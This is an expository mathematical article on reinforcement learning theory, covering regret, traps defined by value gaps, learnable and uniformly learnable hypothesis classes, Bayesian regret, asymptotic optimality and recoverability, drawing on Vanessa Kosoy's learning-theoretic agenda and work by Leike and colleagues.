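# Learnable classes of environments with traps: when one policy can avoid every hypothesis's traps and still learn

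## Environments, regret and traps

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that act in a world they do not fully know and improve by observing the results of their actions. Much of its theory consists of guarantees, which are proofs that some way of acting will, after a period of trial and error, do nearly as well as if the agent had known the world from the start. Such a guarantee requires that the agent can recover from its errors. A delivery robot that turns into the wrong corridor loses a minute, but one that drives off a loading dock may never be able to use what it learned. Learning theorists call a mistake that does lasting harm a trap. Some sets of possible worlds contain traps and still let a single agent learn whichever world it is in, while other sets make this impossible for any agent. Much of the work on which sets allow this comes from Vanessa Kosoy, whose "learning-theoretic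 agenda" aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents in order to make advanced AI safe.

### The setting

Time runs in steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the agent picks an action from a finite set and then receives an observation from another finite set. A history is the list of actions and observations so far. An environment gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. A policy gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities they give to its successive actions and observations.

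*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a tutorial that prepares readers for a newer theory of Kosoy's, illustrates this with a bird in front of three levers. Each lever drops seeds with a fixed chance that the bird does not know. Environments can be much less regular. For example, a lever might always drop seeds unless the bird stepped on it last time, in which case it drops them half the time. This is why the rule has to take in the whole history.

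The agent does not know which environment it faces. It has a hypothesis class, the set of environments it treats as possible. It does know how to score what happens: each step brings a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1, which depends on the history up to that point. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is

$$V_\mu^\pi(\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right].$$

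Here γ is the discount factor, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying by 1−γ keeps the value between 0 and 1, and an agent that earns reward 1 at every step has value exactly 1. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is a rough planning horizon, so an agent with γ closer to 1 plans further ahead. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, and the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the weight.

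This formula uses rewards, but some of the literature uses losses, including the tutorial and the exposition *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. Replacing each loss ℓ with the reward 1 − ℓ converts losses to rewards without changing the size of the differences between policies.

### Regret

The regret of a policy is the value of the best policy for the environment minus the value of the policy in use:

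$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu^\pi(\gamma) = \max_{\pi'} V_\mu^{\pi'}(\gamma) - V_\mu^\pi(\gamma).$$

This is a harsh comparison, since the best policy for μ is the one an agent would follow if it already knew μ. An agent that has to learn about μ will usually have some regret at any given γ, but we can reasonably ask that its regret go to 0 as γ goes to 1.

Suppose the bird spends its first N steps trying levers, gets no reward from them, and then always uses the best lever, which gives a reward every time. Its regret is $1-\gamma^N$, which is at most N(1−γ). With N = 50, regret is about 0.39 at γ = 0.99 and 0.005 at γ = 0.9999. A longer horizon can also allow longer exploration. If N grows like $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, regret still shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. So it makes sense to let the agent's behaviour depend on γ, and to judge a policy family, meaning one policy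 for each γ.

Textbooks more often require total regret to be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the horizon T = 1/(1−γ) takes the place of the number of steps, this is equivalent to scaled regret going to 0, because unscaled regret, which omits the factor (1−γ), is T times scaled regret. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) states one result both ways, as an unscaled bound of order $T^{3/4}$ and a scaled bound of order $T^{-1/4}$. However, many textbook results hold a single policy fixed while T grows, whereas a policy family may change with γ.

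Another common notion of regret is weaker and leaves out permanent damage from earlier episodes. It is used in episodic learning, which divides the timeline into episodes. Either the world resets after each episode, or regret measures only how well the agent did given the situation left by earlier episodes. Kosoy points out that an agent can ruin everything in the third episode and still have sublinear regret in this sense, because even the best policy could not undo the damage from the fourth episode on. She adds that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, since they never stop trying actions at random. That may be fine in a simulator, but not for controlling a spaceship or assisting in surgery, where the agent has to do at least part of its learning in the real setting. Regret as defined above is counted from the first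 step, so it includes the lasting losses from early mistakes.

### Two buttons

An agent faces two buttons, A and B, in one of two possible worlds. In world X, pressing A at the first step gives reward 1 at that step and every later one, while pressing B gives reward 0 forever. In world Y, the rewards are swapped. Later presses change nothing. The agent knows all of this except which world it is in, and it can't observe anything before the first press that would tell it.

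A policy's regret here depends only on the probability p that it presses A at the first step. In world X the best policy has value 1 and this one has value p, so its regret is 1 − p. In world Y its regret is p. The two regrets add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2, and tossing a fair coin achieves exactly 1/2 in both worlds. A policy family may use a different p for each γ, but the two regrets still add up to 1 at every γ, so they cannot both go to 0 however patient the agent is. More computing power does not help either. The agent learns with certainty which world it is in right after the first step, but by then the knowledge cannot reduce its regret.

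Letting the agent wait could help only if waiting gave it information. To see this, consider a third action, waiting, that earns 0 and reveals nothing. If the agent's first action other than waiting is A with probability $p_A$ and B with probability $p_B$, its value is at most $p_A$ in world X and at most $p_B$ in world Y. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the regrets in the two worlds add up to at least 1.

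In Kosoy's version, the agent gets reward 1 as long as it takes action a, but taking b even once sends it to a state with reward 0 forever. The rival environment swaps a and b, so again a wrong first action traps the agent permanently. The tutorial with the bird traces its version, in which one move leads to heaven and the other to hell, to Marcus Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. It also describes an agent that gives the two worlds probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. This agent does best on average by betting on the likelier world, but its regret is 1 if the other world is the true one.

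Each world taken alone is easy: press the good button. The difficulty belongs to the pair. A class of environments is learnable when one policy family has regret going to 0 in every member, and {X, Y} is about the smallest class that is not. (The calculation treats X and Y as separate hypotheses; with one world and a fair coin inside it to decide which button pays, even the best policy would earn only 1/2 on average.)

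### What makes an action a trap

For a history h, let $V^*(h)$ be the highest value the agent can obtain from h onwards, counting time from h. Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the highest value it can obtain if it takes action a next and acts optimally afterwards. The gap $V^*(h)-Q^*(h,a)$ is the value the agent loses by taking a, and it is never negative. The action a is a trap at h if the gap stays above some positive constant as γ goes to 1.

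In world X, button B has a gap of 1 at every γ, so it is a trap there, and A is a trap in world Y. Even if the wrong button lowered the reward by only 0.1 at every step from then on, it would still be a trap, and no policy could keep its regret below 0.05 in both worlds.

The reason for defining traps by this gap is an identity that Kosoy proves for general environments in an earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Regret is the discounted sum of the gaps along the way:

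$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu^\pi(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(V^*(h_t)-Q^*(h_t,a_t)\right)\right].$$

An ordinary mistake, say ten wasted steps, has a gap of at most about 10(1−γ). Kosoy's 2019 paper gives a general estimate of the same form for errors that are not fatal, (1−γ) times a quantity that depends on the environment. An agent's regret will therefore still vanish if the number of ordinary mistakes grows more slowly than 1/(1−γ). But even a single trap with gap c, taken at step t with probability p, adds at least $p\gamma^t c$ to regret. For a trap near the start, p therefore has to go to 0 as γ goes to 1. A policy family can achieve this by becoming more careful as γ increases, but a single policy with a fixed chance of falling into the trap cannot.

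In any environment, at least one action at each history is not a trap, because at every γ at least one action is the best available and has a gap of 0. Kosoy defines safe actions for finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and where the next state depends only on the current state and action. She takes the limit of $Q^*$ as γ goes to 1 and calls an action safe if it attains the highest limit at its state, so every state has at least one safe action.

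### Traps and states of no return

The 2019 paper and the tutorial use "trap" for the state in which the agent ends up, so hell is the trap. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's survey of the programme, uses the word loosely for any irreversible transition, such as jumping off a cliff. The definition by gaps is narrower. Under that definition, a door that locks behind the agent is not a trap if the room beyond is as good as the one it left. Once the agent is in hell, where every action earns 0 for ever, none of its remaining actions is a trap.

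Every trap is irreversible, but many irreversible actions are harmless. If the agent can undo an action, meaning it can return in K steps on average to a situation as good as the one it left, then the gap is at most K(1−γ). This goes to 0 as γ goes to 1, so the action is not a trap.

A trap is an action that does worse than some alternative, so an irreversible change is not necessarily a trap. This definition answers an objection from physics. By the second law of thermodynamics, a closed system does not go back from high entropy to low, so no real process can be fully reversed. If a trap were a set of states with no way out, any theory that required an agent to avoid traps would exclude every environment in which the second law holds, including ours. Kosoy's example is the heat death of the universe, which may well be a state that nobody can escape or avoid. If so, as γ goes to 1, nearly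 all the weight falls on the time after the heat death, every action comes to have the same value, and nothing is a trap.

This answers the objection, but the definition is somewhat too lenient. In a universe that is certain to end, an action that brings the end forward by a billion years also doesn't count as a trap. Kosoy concedes that the definition is not very useful in such a case. Measuring the gap as a fraction of $V^*(h)$ fixes this if the reward is 0 after the universe ends, but if the reward is 1/2, the fraction also goes to 0.

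### A matter of degree

The trouble comes from taking the limit. Real agents have some particular degree of patience, and at a fixed γ the gap is just a number. Suppose the wrong button leads to reward 0 for N steps and to reward 1 ever after, while the right button gives 1 throughout. The gap is $1-\gamma^N$. Now suppose that the world ends after N steps whatever anyone does, that everything earns 0 from then on, and that the wrong button forfeits all the reward before the end. The gap is again $1-\gamma^N$. For N = 1,000 it takes these values:

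| γ | Horizon 1/(1−γ), in steps | Value lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 100 | over 0.999 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.095 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 0.010 |

Neither button is a trap in the limit as γ goes to 1. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that consequences lasting a long but finite time become negligible in this limit. But an agent with a horizon of 100 steps loses almost everything by pressing the wrong button, and for that agent a setback of 1,000 steps is as bad as a permanent one.

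At a fixed γ, Kosoy treats "trap" as a fuzzy term for an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value. She compares this to the study of algorithms, which usually starts with how running time grows with input size, although people ultimately care about the time on particular inputs of finite size. The limit gives clean definitions and theorems, but applying them to an agent with a given horizon requires concrete bounds on the gaps and a decision about how large a loss counts as substantial.

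## Learnability defined without a prior

The two-button pair is not learnable because no policy family can bring its regret to 0 in both worlds. With infinitely many environments there are several ways to say that one family does well in all of them, and they are not equivalent. Let H be a hypothesis class, and let $\pi_\gamma$ be the policy that a family uses at discount factor γ. The class H is learnable if some policy family satisfies

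$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\mathrm{Reg}_\mu^{\pi_\gamma}(\gamma)=0\quad\text{for every }\mu\in H.$$

It is uniformly learnable if some family satisfies

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\;\sup_{\mu\in H}\mathrm{Reg}_\mu^{\pi_\gamma}(\gamma)=0.$$

A prior ζ assigns probabilities to the environments in H. It is learnable if some family satisfies

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\zeta}\left[\mathrm{Reg}_\mu^{\pi_\gamma}(\gamma)\right]=0.$$

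The quantity inside this last limit is the Bayesian regret, the average of the regrets weighted by the prior. The first two definitions do not use probabilities over environments.

Suppose we want regret below 0.01. In a learnable class, each environment has a threshold for γ above which regret stays below 0.01, but these thresholds may get arbitrarily close to 1. Uniform learnability requires one threshold that works for every environment. A finite class always has a highest threshold, so the two definitions agree for finite classes. An infinite class can be learnable without being uniformly learnable, even when there are no traps.

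### Locks of every length

An example adapted from a game by Kosoy shows the difference. A lock has two keys, 0 and 1, and its password is a string of n bits. After n key presses, the lock either opens or rejects the attempt, and after a rejection the agent can start again. Typing gives no reward until the lock opens. The agent gets a reward of 1 on the step that opens the lock and on every later step, as long as it keeps pressing 0. Pressing 1 locks it again with the same password. The agent can see whether the lock is waiting for more digits, has just rejected an attempt, or is open. The hypothesis class contains one such environment for every length n and every password of that length.

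No action here is a trap, since an agent that knows the password can always open the lock in fewer than 2n presses. The class is also learnable. The agent types until the first rejection, which reveals the password's length, and then tries the remaining passwords in order. It opens the lock within $n2^n$ presses, so its regret is at most $n2^n(1-\gamma)$. For any particular lock, this bound goes to 0 as γ goes to 1.

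To see that the class is not uniformly learnable, fix γ and n and average over all $2^n$ passwords. Each rejection rules out only one password. After t + 1 presses the agent has completed at most (t + 1)/n attempts, so its chance of having opened the lock is at most $(t+1)/(n2^n)$. Its average value is therefore at most

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\frac{t+1}{n2^n}=\frac{1}{n2^n(1-\gamma)}.$$

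An agent that knew the password would have value $\gamma^{n-1}$. So whatever policy the agent uses, some password of length n gives it regret of at least

$$\gamma^{n-1}-\frac{1}{n2^n(1-\gamma)}.$$

For this to be close to 1, the password has to be short compared with the horizon 1/(1−γ), so that typing it costs little, while the number of possible passwords has to be large compared with the horizon. Both are easy to arrange once the horizon is long:

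| γ | Password length in bits | Presses needed to try every password | Regret on some lock is at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 5 | 160 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 10,240 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 16 | about 1 million | 0.98 |
| 0.9999 | 22 | about 92 million | 0.997 |

As γ goes to 1, the regret on each lock goes to 0, but the worst-case regret over all locks goes to 1. Learnability therefore means that a sufficiently patient agent will do well in each environment, but it doesn't limit how patient the agent has to be.

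### One policy or one for each horizon

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls the first definition "non-anytime" learnability, because the policy may change with γ. The natural anytime version requires a single policy whose regret goes to 0 in every member of the class. The search through passwords doesn't depend on γ, so the locks are learnable in this stronger sense too.

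When there are traps, the two versions can differ. Add a third action to the two-button worlds: studying, which earns 0 and names one of the buttons. The named button is the good one with probability 0.6, independently each time. An agent can study N times and then press the button named more often. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance of a wrong press to $e^{-0.02N}$, so regret in either world is at most

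$$N(1-\gamma)+e^{-0.02N}.$$

If N grows like $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, both terms go to 0. At γ = 0.99999 this means 316 rounds of study and a regret of at most about 0.005.

No single policy can do this. Any finite run of study results has a positive probability in both worlds. So if a policy has some chance of pressing A first in world X, it also has some chance q > 0 of pressing A first in world Y. This q does not depend on γ, so the policy's regret in Y is at least q in the limit as γ goes to 1. The same argument applies to pressing B in world X. A policy that never presses either button has regret 1 in both worlds. The agent has to study longer when its horizon is longer, because a wrong press then loses more steps of reward.

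### Checking finite subsets

A class is countable if its members can be put in a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. For example, the environments that a computer program can describe form a countable class, because there are countably many programs. A countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is learnable.

To prove this, let $H_n$ be the first n environments on the list, and let $\pi^n_\gamma$ be a family that learns $H_n$. For each γ, let f(γ) be the largest n ≤ 1/(1−γ) for which $\pi^n_\gamma$ has regret below 1/n in every member of $H_n$. If no n qualifies, set f(γ) = 1. The combined family uses $\pi^{f(\gamma)}_\gamma$ at each γ.

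Any given n qualifies once γ is close enough to 1, because only finitely many regrets have to fall below 1/n. So f(γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Once f(γ) is at least k and greater than 1, the combined family's regret in the environment μₖ is below 1/f(γ), which goes to 0. The combined family therefore learns the whole class.

The converse is immediate, since a family that learns a class also learns every subset of it. If a countable class is not learnable, some finite subset of it is already not learnable. Checking pairs of hypotheses is not always enough to find such a subset, because the smallest one can have more than two members. Suppose there are three buttons and three worlds, and in world i pressing button i first gives reward 0 forever, while pressing either of the other two first gives reward 1 forever. For any two of these worlds, the remaining button is safe in both.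 With all three worlds, a policy's chances of pressing each button first add up to 1, and its chance of pressing button i first is its regret in world i. Its regret is therefore at least 1/3 in at least one world.

The theorem also fails for uncountable classes. Suppose each environment has its own infinite sequence of bits, and at every step the agent guesses the next bit, sees whether it was right and gets 1 if it was. Any finite set of sequences is learnable because the observations reveal each bit, and after finitely many steps only one sequence in the set still fits. But no family of policies learns the class of all infinite sequences. If the sequence is generated by fair coin tosses, any policy guesses right half the time on average, so its average regret is 1/2 at every γ. If a family's regret went to 0 for every sequence, its average regret would also go to 0, because regret lies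 between 0 and 1. The subset of sequences that some program can generate is countable and learnable.

### Regret averaged over a prior

For countable classes, learnability defined member by member is closely linked to Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent has a prior and does as well as it can on average. Given any non-dogmatic prior on a countable class, meaning one that gives every member a probability above zero, a policy family learns the class exactly when its Bayesian regret goes to 0.

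For the first direction, the Bayesian regret is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $\zeta(\mu)\,\mathrm{Reg}_\mu^{\pi_\gamma}(\gamma)$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu^{\pi_\gamma}(\gamma)\;\le\;\frac{\text{Bayesian regret}}{\zeta(\mu)},$$

and if the numerator goes to 0, so does the regret in μ. For the other direction, pick any ε > 0. Some finite set of environments carries all but ε/2 of the prior's weight. The rest contribute at most ε/2 to the average, since no regret exceeds 1. The regrets in the finite set are all below ε/2 once γ is close enough to 1, and from then on the average is below ε.

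It follows that Bayes-optimal agents with a non-dogmatic prior learn every learnable countable class. A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes average value under the prior, which is the same as minimizing Bayesian regret because the best policy's value in each environment does not depend on what the agent does. If some family of policies learns a countable class, its Bayesian regret goes to 0 under any non-dogmatic prior. The Bayes-optimal family's Bayesian regret is no higher at any γ, so it also learns the class.

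*Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* proves this last result by exchanging the limit with the infinite sum over environments. The exchange requires the regret in each environment to have a limit, which is assumed without proof. Splitting the prior into a finite part and a small remainder avoids this assumption.

No prior can give positive probability to each of uncountably many environments, so no prior on an uncountable class is non-dogmatic. When single environments can have probability zero, a family of policies can have vanishing Bayesian regret without learning the class. Suppose pressing A always pays 1, pressing B always pays 0, and the agent observes a sequence of bits that doesn't affect its rewards. There is one environment for each infinite sequence, and under the prior the bits are independent fair coin flips. A policy could press B until it sees a one,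 and A from then on. Its Bayesian regret would be at most 2(1−γ), which goes to 0 as γ goes to 1, but its regret in the environment that shows only zeros would be 1 for every γ.

### What is left of the contrast

For a countable learnable class, then, the same families count as learning under the Bayesian and prior-free definitions, whichever non-dogmatic prior is used. The prior does affect how soon the guarantee becomes useful. If an environment has prior probability 1/1,000, a Bayesian regret of 0.01 guarantees nothing about it, because the bound on its regret is 10. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 there, the Bayesian regret has to be at most 0.0001.

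*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how long an agent can reasonably put off learning. There are n slot machines, each with n + 1 arms. On every machine, the first arm pays 1 − ε, one other arm pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. The arm that pays 1 is different on each machine. The agent knows all this but does not know which machine it has. If ε is small enough, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first arm forever and never finds out which machine it has. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, its total reward over 1,000 steps is 1 less than it would get by always pulling the best arm.

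The paper compares this with Thompson sampling, which draws an environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Thompson sampling tries 500 arms on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 500 in reward over the same 1,000 steps. For the Bayes-optimal agent, the search becomes worthwhile only when the horizon reaches roughly half a million steps, because searching loses about 500 in reward and gains 0.001 per step afterwards. The theorem that Bayes-optimal families learn concerns horizons longer than that.

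When a class is not learnable, a Bayes-optimal policy still exists, but it may do very badly in the true environment, as when an agent bets on the likelier of the two buttons and is wrong. The best-known case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments, a class that is not learnable because it contains the two-button pair. Leike and colleagues report an earlier result that a sufficiently bad prior can make such an agent follow an arbitrarily bad policy, as long as the policy earns some reward. This does not contradict the theorem. If most of the prior's weight is on worlds where any departure from a certain routine brings reward 0 forever, the agent will stick to the routine and never discover that it is in a different world.

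Kosoy gives several reasons in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* for wanting guarantees that hold in each environment. One is that we can say an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact, so a theory of such guarantees describes what agents can learn and how much data they need. She expects this to matter for alignment because, if an AI is to learn human values, someone has to check that it can get enough information in a practical amount of time. Another reason is that we live in only one universe, and it is not clear why doing well on average over an ensemble of universes should mean doing well in ours. She also points to humans, who evolved to gather berries and run away from lions but turned out to be able to design rockets.

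The equivalence theorem resolves the second worry when the class is countable, learnable and contains our universe. But Kosoy doubts that a realistic agent's hypotheses would include the true one.

### Regret and description length

The locks also bear on how much regret an agent should expect while it learns. A natural hope is that simple environments are quick to learn. Kosoy considers environments whose underlying states the agent can always travel between, which rules out traps. She measures an environment's complexity by K, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Since K is roughly the amount of information the agent has to acquire, one might hope for a bound on total regret over T steps of the form

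$$K^{\alpha}\,\tau^{\beta}\,T^{\delta},\qquad \delta<1,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here τ is the diameter, which measures how long it takes to get from one state to another, and α, β and δ are constants. There is some precedent for this. Kosoy cites a result by Russo and Van Roy that regret in bandit problems, where each arm has fixed odds, scales with the square root of the prior's entropy, which is another measure of how much there is to learn.

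Her password game rules out such a bound. The password has n + 1 bits, K is about n for a typical password and τ is n + 1, but finding the password takes on the order of $2^n$ steps. Over $T=2^n$ steps, an agent can complete only about $2^n/(n+1)$ attempts, and there are $2^{n+1}$ possible passwords. It will probably earn nothing, so its regret is close to T. The bound would be a polynomial in n times $2^{\delta n}$, which becomes far smaller than $2^n$ as n grows. With n = 40, α = β = 1 and δ = 1/2, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 1.7 billion, while the actual regret is about a trillion.

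The agent needs only n + 1 bits of information, but a rejected attempt provides a tiny fraction of one bit. So the number of bits to be learned is a poor guide to learning time when information arrives this slowly.

The example does not rule out a bound with an extra factor of $2^K$. The equivalence proof above also produces a factor of this size. If a simplicity prior gives an environment with description length K a probability of about $2^{-K}$, then dividing the Bayesian regret by that probability multiplies it by about $2^K$. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats the password problem as a fault in the usual form of the guarantees, not in the agent, since no agent could guess the password faster.

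### Doing as well as possible from here

There is another standard for learning agents that sounds similar to learnability but is much more forgiving about traps. A policy π is asymptotically optimal in a class if, for every μ in the class,

$$V_\mu^*(h_t)-V_\mu^\pi(h_t)\to 0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty,$$

where $h_t$ is the history that π has produced in μ by time t, and both values count only rewards from then on. The discounting stays fixed while time goes to infinity. At each moment the standard compares the agent with the best continuation from wherever its own past actions have left it.

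Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced two versions in 2011, which Leike and colleagues restate. In the strong version, the gap goes to 0 with probability 1. In the weak version, only the gap's average over time has to go to 0, so the agent may make bad mistakes forever if the share of time they take up goes to 0. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling achieves a third version, in which the expected gap goes to 0, for every countable class, including those with traps. No deterministic policy can achieve the strong version in general, because the agent has to keep exploring. When Leike and colleagues wrote, it was an open question whether a randomized policy could.

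In the two-button worlds, every policy is asymptotically optimal, because later presses change nothing and the gap is exactly 0 from the second step onwards. This includes a policy that enters the bad state in both worlds and has a regret of 1 in each. Since the class is unlearnable, asymptotic optimality cannot substitute for learnability.

Asymptotic optimality can even require an agent to enter traps. Suppose an agent earns 1/2 per step in a room with a door. In one world the door leads to reward 1 forever, in the other to reward 0 forever, and the agent can only find out which world it is in by opening the door. In the first world, an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually open it, because otherwise it stays about 1/2 short of the optimum. But the two worlds look identical until the door opens, so the agent is just as certain to open it in the second. Leike and colleagues make the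 same point, warning that such an agent has to explore every trap in case there is treasure inside.

Low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality either. Another of their examples has two arms, one that always gives reward 1 and one that always gives reward 0, and a policy that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The policy's total regret grows only logarithmically. But with a fixed discount factor γ, the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value is at least 1 − γ at each of those steps, so it does not converge to 0.

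### Recoverability

Leike and colleagues get from asymptotic optimality to low regret by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. An environment μ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi^*}\!\left[V_\mu^*(h_t)\right]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\!\left[V_\mu^*(h_t)\right]\right|\to 0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty,$$

where π* is the best policy for μ. Here one agent acts optimally all along, while another follows the worst possible policy until time t and then switches to optimal behaviour. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their prospects at time t vanishes as t grows. In the two-button worlds it stays at 1 forever, so they are not recoverable.

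Whether an environment is recoverable depends partly on the discounting. Suppose the worst policy can leave the agent 50 steps away from where it should be. With a fixed γ of 0.99, the agent loses about 0.39 of the value on the trip back, whether at step 100 or step one million, so the environment is not recoverable. Leike and colleagues therefore allow more general discount weights, such as $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. The agent's effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the number of steps from time t that carry all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight. With these example weights, it grows roughly like the square root of t, so a 50-step detour eventually becomes negligible.

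Their theorem concerns $R_m$, which is how much less undiscounted reward a policy collects over its first m steps than the best policy for those steps. Suppose the true environment is recoverable, the policy is asymptotically optimal in expectation, and the discount weights are positive, never increase, and have an effective horizon that grows more slowly than t. Then $R_m$ grows more slowly than m.

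The argument compares the policy π with any rival at a late time t. The rival's expected future reward is at most the best attainable from where the rival stands. By recoverability, this is nearly the same as the best attainable from where π stands. By asymptotic optimality, π gets nearly that much. So from some time $t_0$ on, the rival's discounted lead is below any chosen ε. A lemma then turns this into a bound on the undiscounted lead over m steps:

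$$t_0+\varepsilon(m-t_0+1)+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,H_m(\varepsilon).$$

This divided by m goes to ε, which we can make as small as we like. The theorem gives no rate, because $t_0$ can be arbitrarily large.

If one policy has sublinear $R_m$ in every member of a class, it learns the class in the anytime sense. This is because the scaled discounted value is a weighted average of the average rewards over the first m steps, with weight $(1-\gamma)^2 m\gamma^{m-1}$ on each m. Discounted regret is therefore at most the same weighted average of $R_m/m$. As γ goes to 1, the weight moves to larger m, where $R_m/m$ is small. For example, Thompson sampling with one fixed set of discount weights learns any countable class whose members are all recoverable under those weights.

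The weights have to stay fixed while γ goes to 1. In the paper's algorithm, the agent follows each sampled environment's best policy for a whole effective horizon. If someone retuned the algorithm for each γ, a wrong first guess could lose a constant share of the total value, however close γ was to 1.

Without recoverability, even the best discounted policy can have linear undiscounted regret. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and then 0 forever, and another gives 1/2 forever. With γ = 0.9, the first has value 0.65 and the second 0.5, so the optimal agent presses the first button and, after ten steps, gets 1/2 less per step forever than it would have from the second.

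Recoverability is sufficient for this route to learnability, but it is much stronger than necessary. Suppose a world has a cliff, where one known action, jumping, gives reward 0 forever and another gives reward 1. This world is not recoverable, because the worst policy jumps at once. Yet the class containing only this world is learnable, because the agent can follow the best policy, which never jumps. The same holds for any finite collection of worlds that differ only in the fixed probabilities with which some levers give a reward, as long as the cliff is in the same place in all of them.

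## A single policy that avoids every hypothesis's traps

Recoverability is a stronger condition than learning requires. We can find a condition that every learnable class must meet by asking which actions can make regret large. The condition follows from an identity that takes only a few lines to prove: regret is the discounted sum of the gaps $V^*-Q^*$ along the agent's path.

### Adding up the gaps

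Fix an environment μ, a policy π and a discount factor γ, and let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ be the best attainable values in μ. The best value after an action combines the reward at that step with the discounted value of the situation it leads to:

$$Q^*(h_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\,r_t+\gamma V^*(h_{t+1})\;\middle|\;h_t,a_t\right].$$

The best policy's value is $V^*(h_0)$. Along any sequence of histories, including one full of blunders, this equals

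$$V^*(h_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(V^*(h_t)-\gamma V^*(h_{t+1})\right),$$

because each term cancels against its neighbour and what remains at the far end shrinks to 0. Now subtract what the agent actually collects, $(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$:

$$V^*(h_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(V^*(h_t)-\left[(1-\gamma)\,r_t+\gamma V^*(h_{t+1})\right]\right).$$

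Finally, average over the histories that π produces in μ. The left side becomes the regret, and the square bracket averages to $Q^*(h_t,a_t)$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu^\pi(\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(V^*(h_t)-Q^*(h_t,a_t)\right)\right].$$

In the 2019 paper, Kosoy proves the identity this way for finite Markov decision processes. The steps do not depend on the number of states, and *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* shows that any environment becomes a Markov decision process if each history counts as a state.

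The bird that wastes its first N steps has a gap of 1 − γ at each of them. With discounting, these gaps add up to $1-\gamma^N$, the regret calculated earlier. An agent that presses the wrong one of two buttons has a gap of 1 at the first step and 0 at every later step, so a lasting loss is counted in full at the step where the agent could still have prevented it.

Other performance measures don't count that step. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that asymptotic optimality and regret measured relative to past errors both count an agent in hell as successful. The identity also follows the agent's own path, but $V^*$ just before the wrong press still includes the chance of reaching heaven, so it does count that step.

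*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) instead sets a lower target, the long-run average reward that an agent can still be certain of attaining after any finite sequence of actions. If the environments in a countable class satisfy a stability condition, one policy can reach this target in all of them. But in both two-button worlds the target is 0, because the finite sequence may have begun with the wrong button.

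### How many costly actions low regret allows

None of the gaps is negative, so the terms with a gap of at least ε cannot add up to more than the total. If the regret is at most δ, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi\left[\sum_{t\,:\,V^*(h_t)-Q^*(h_t,a_t)\,\ge\,\varepsilon}\gamma^t\right]\le\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

The left side is the expected discounted number of actions that lose at least ε of value, where an action at step t counts as $\gamma^t$. If regret is 0.001 and ε is 0.1, this number is at most 0.01. Since regret never exceeds 1, the number is at most 1/ε for any policy.

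This also limits the chance of taking any action that loses at least ε in value. Each action in the first horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps has a discount weight of at least 1/e, so the chance of one or more such actions there is at most about 2.72 δ/ε, or 0.027 in the example. Over M horizons, the factor of 2.72 becomes about $e^M$. If a policy family learns μ, δ goes to 0, so for any fixed ε and M, the chance of such an action in the first M horizons also goes to 0.

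Joint trap avoidance is necessary for learnability, because to learn a class, a single policy family must avoid the traps of whichever hypothesis in the class is true.

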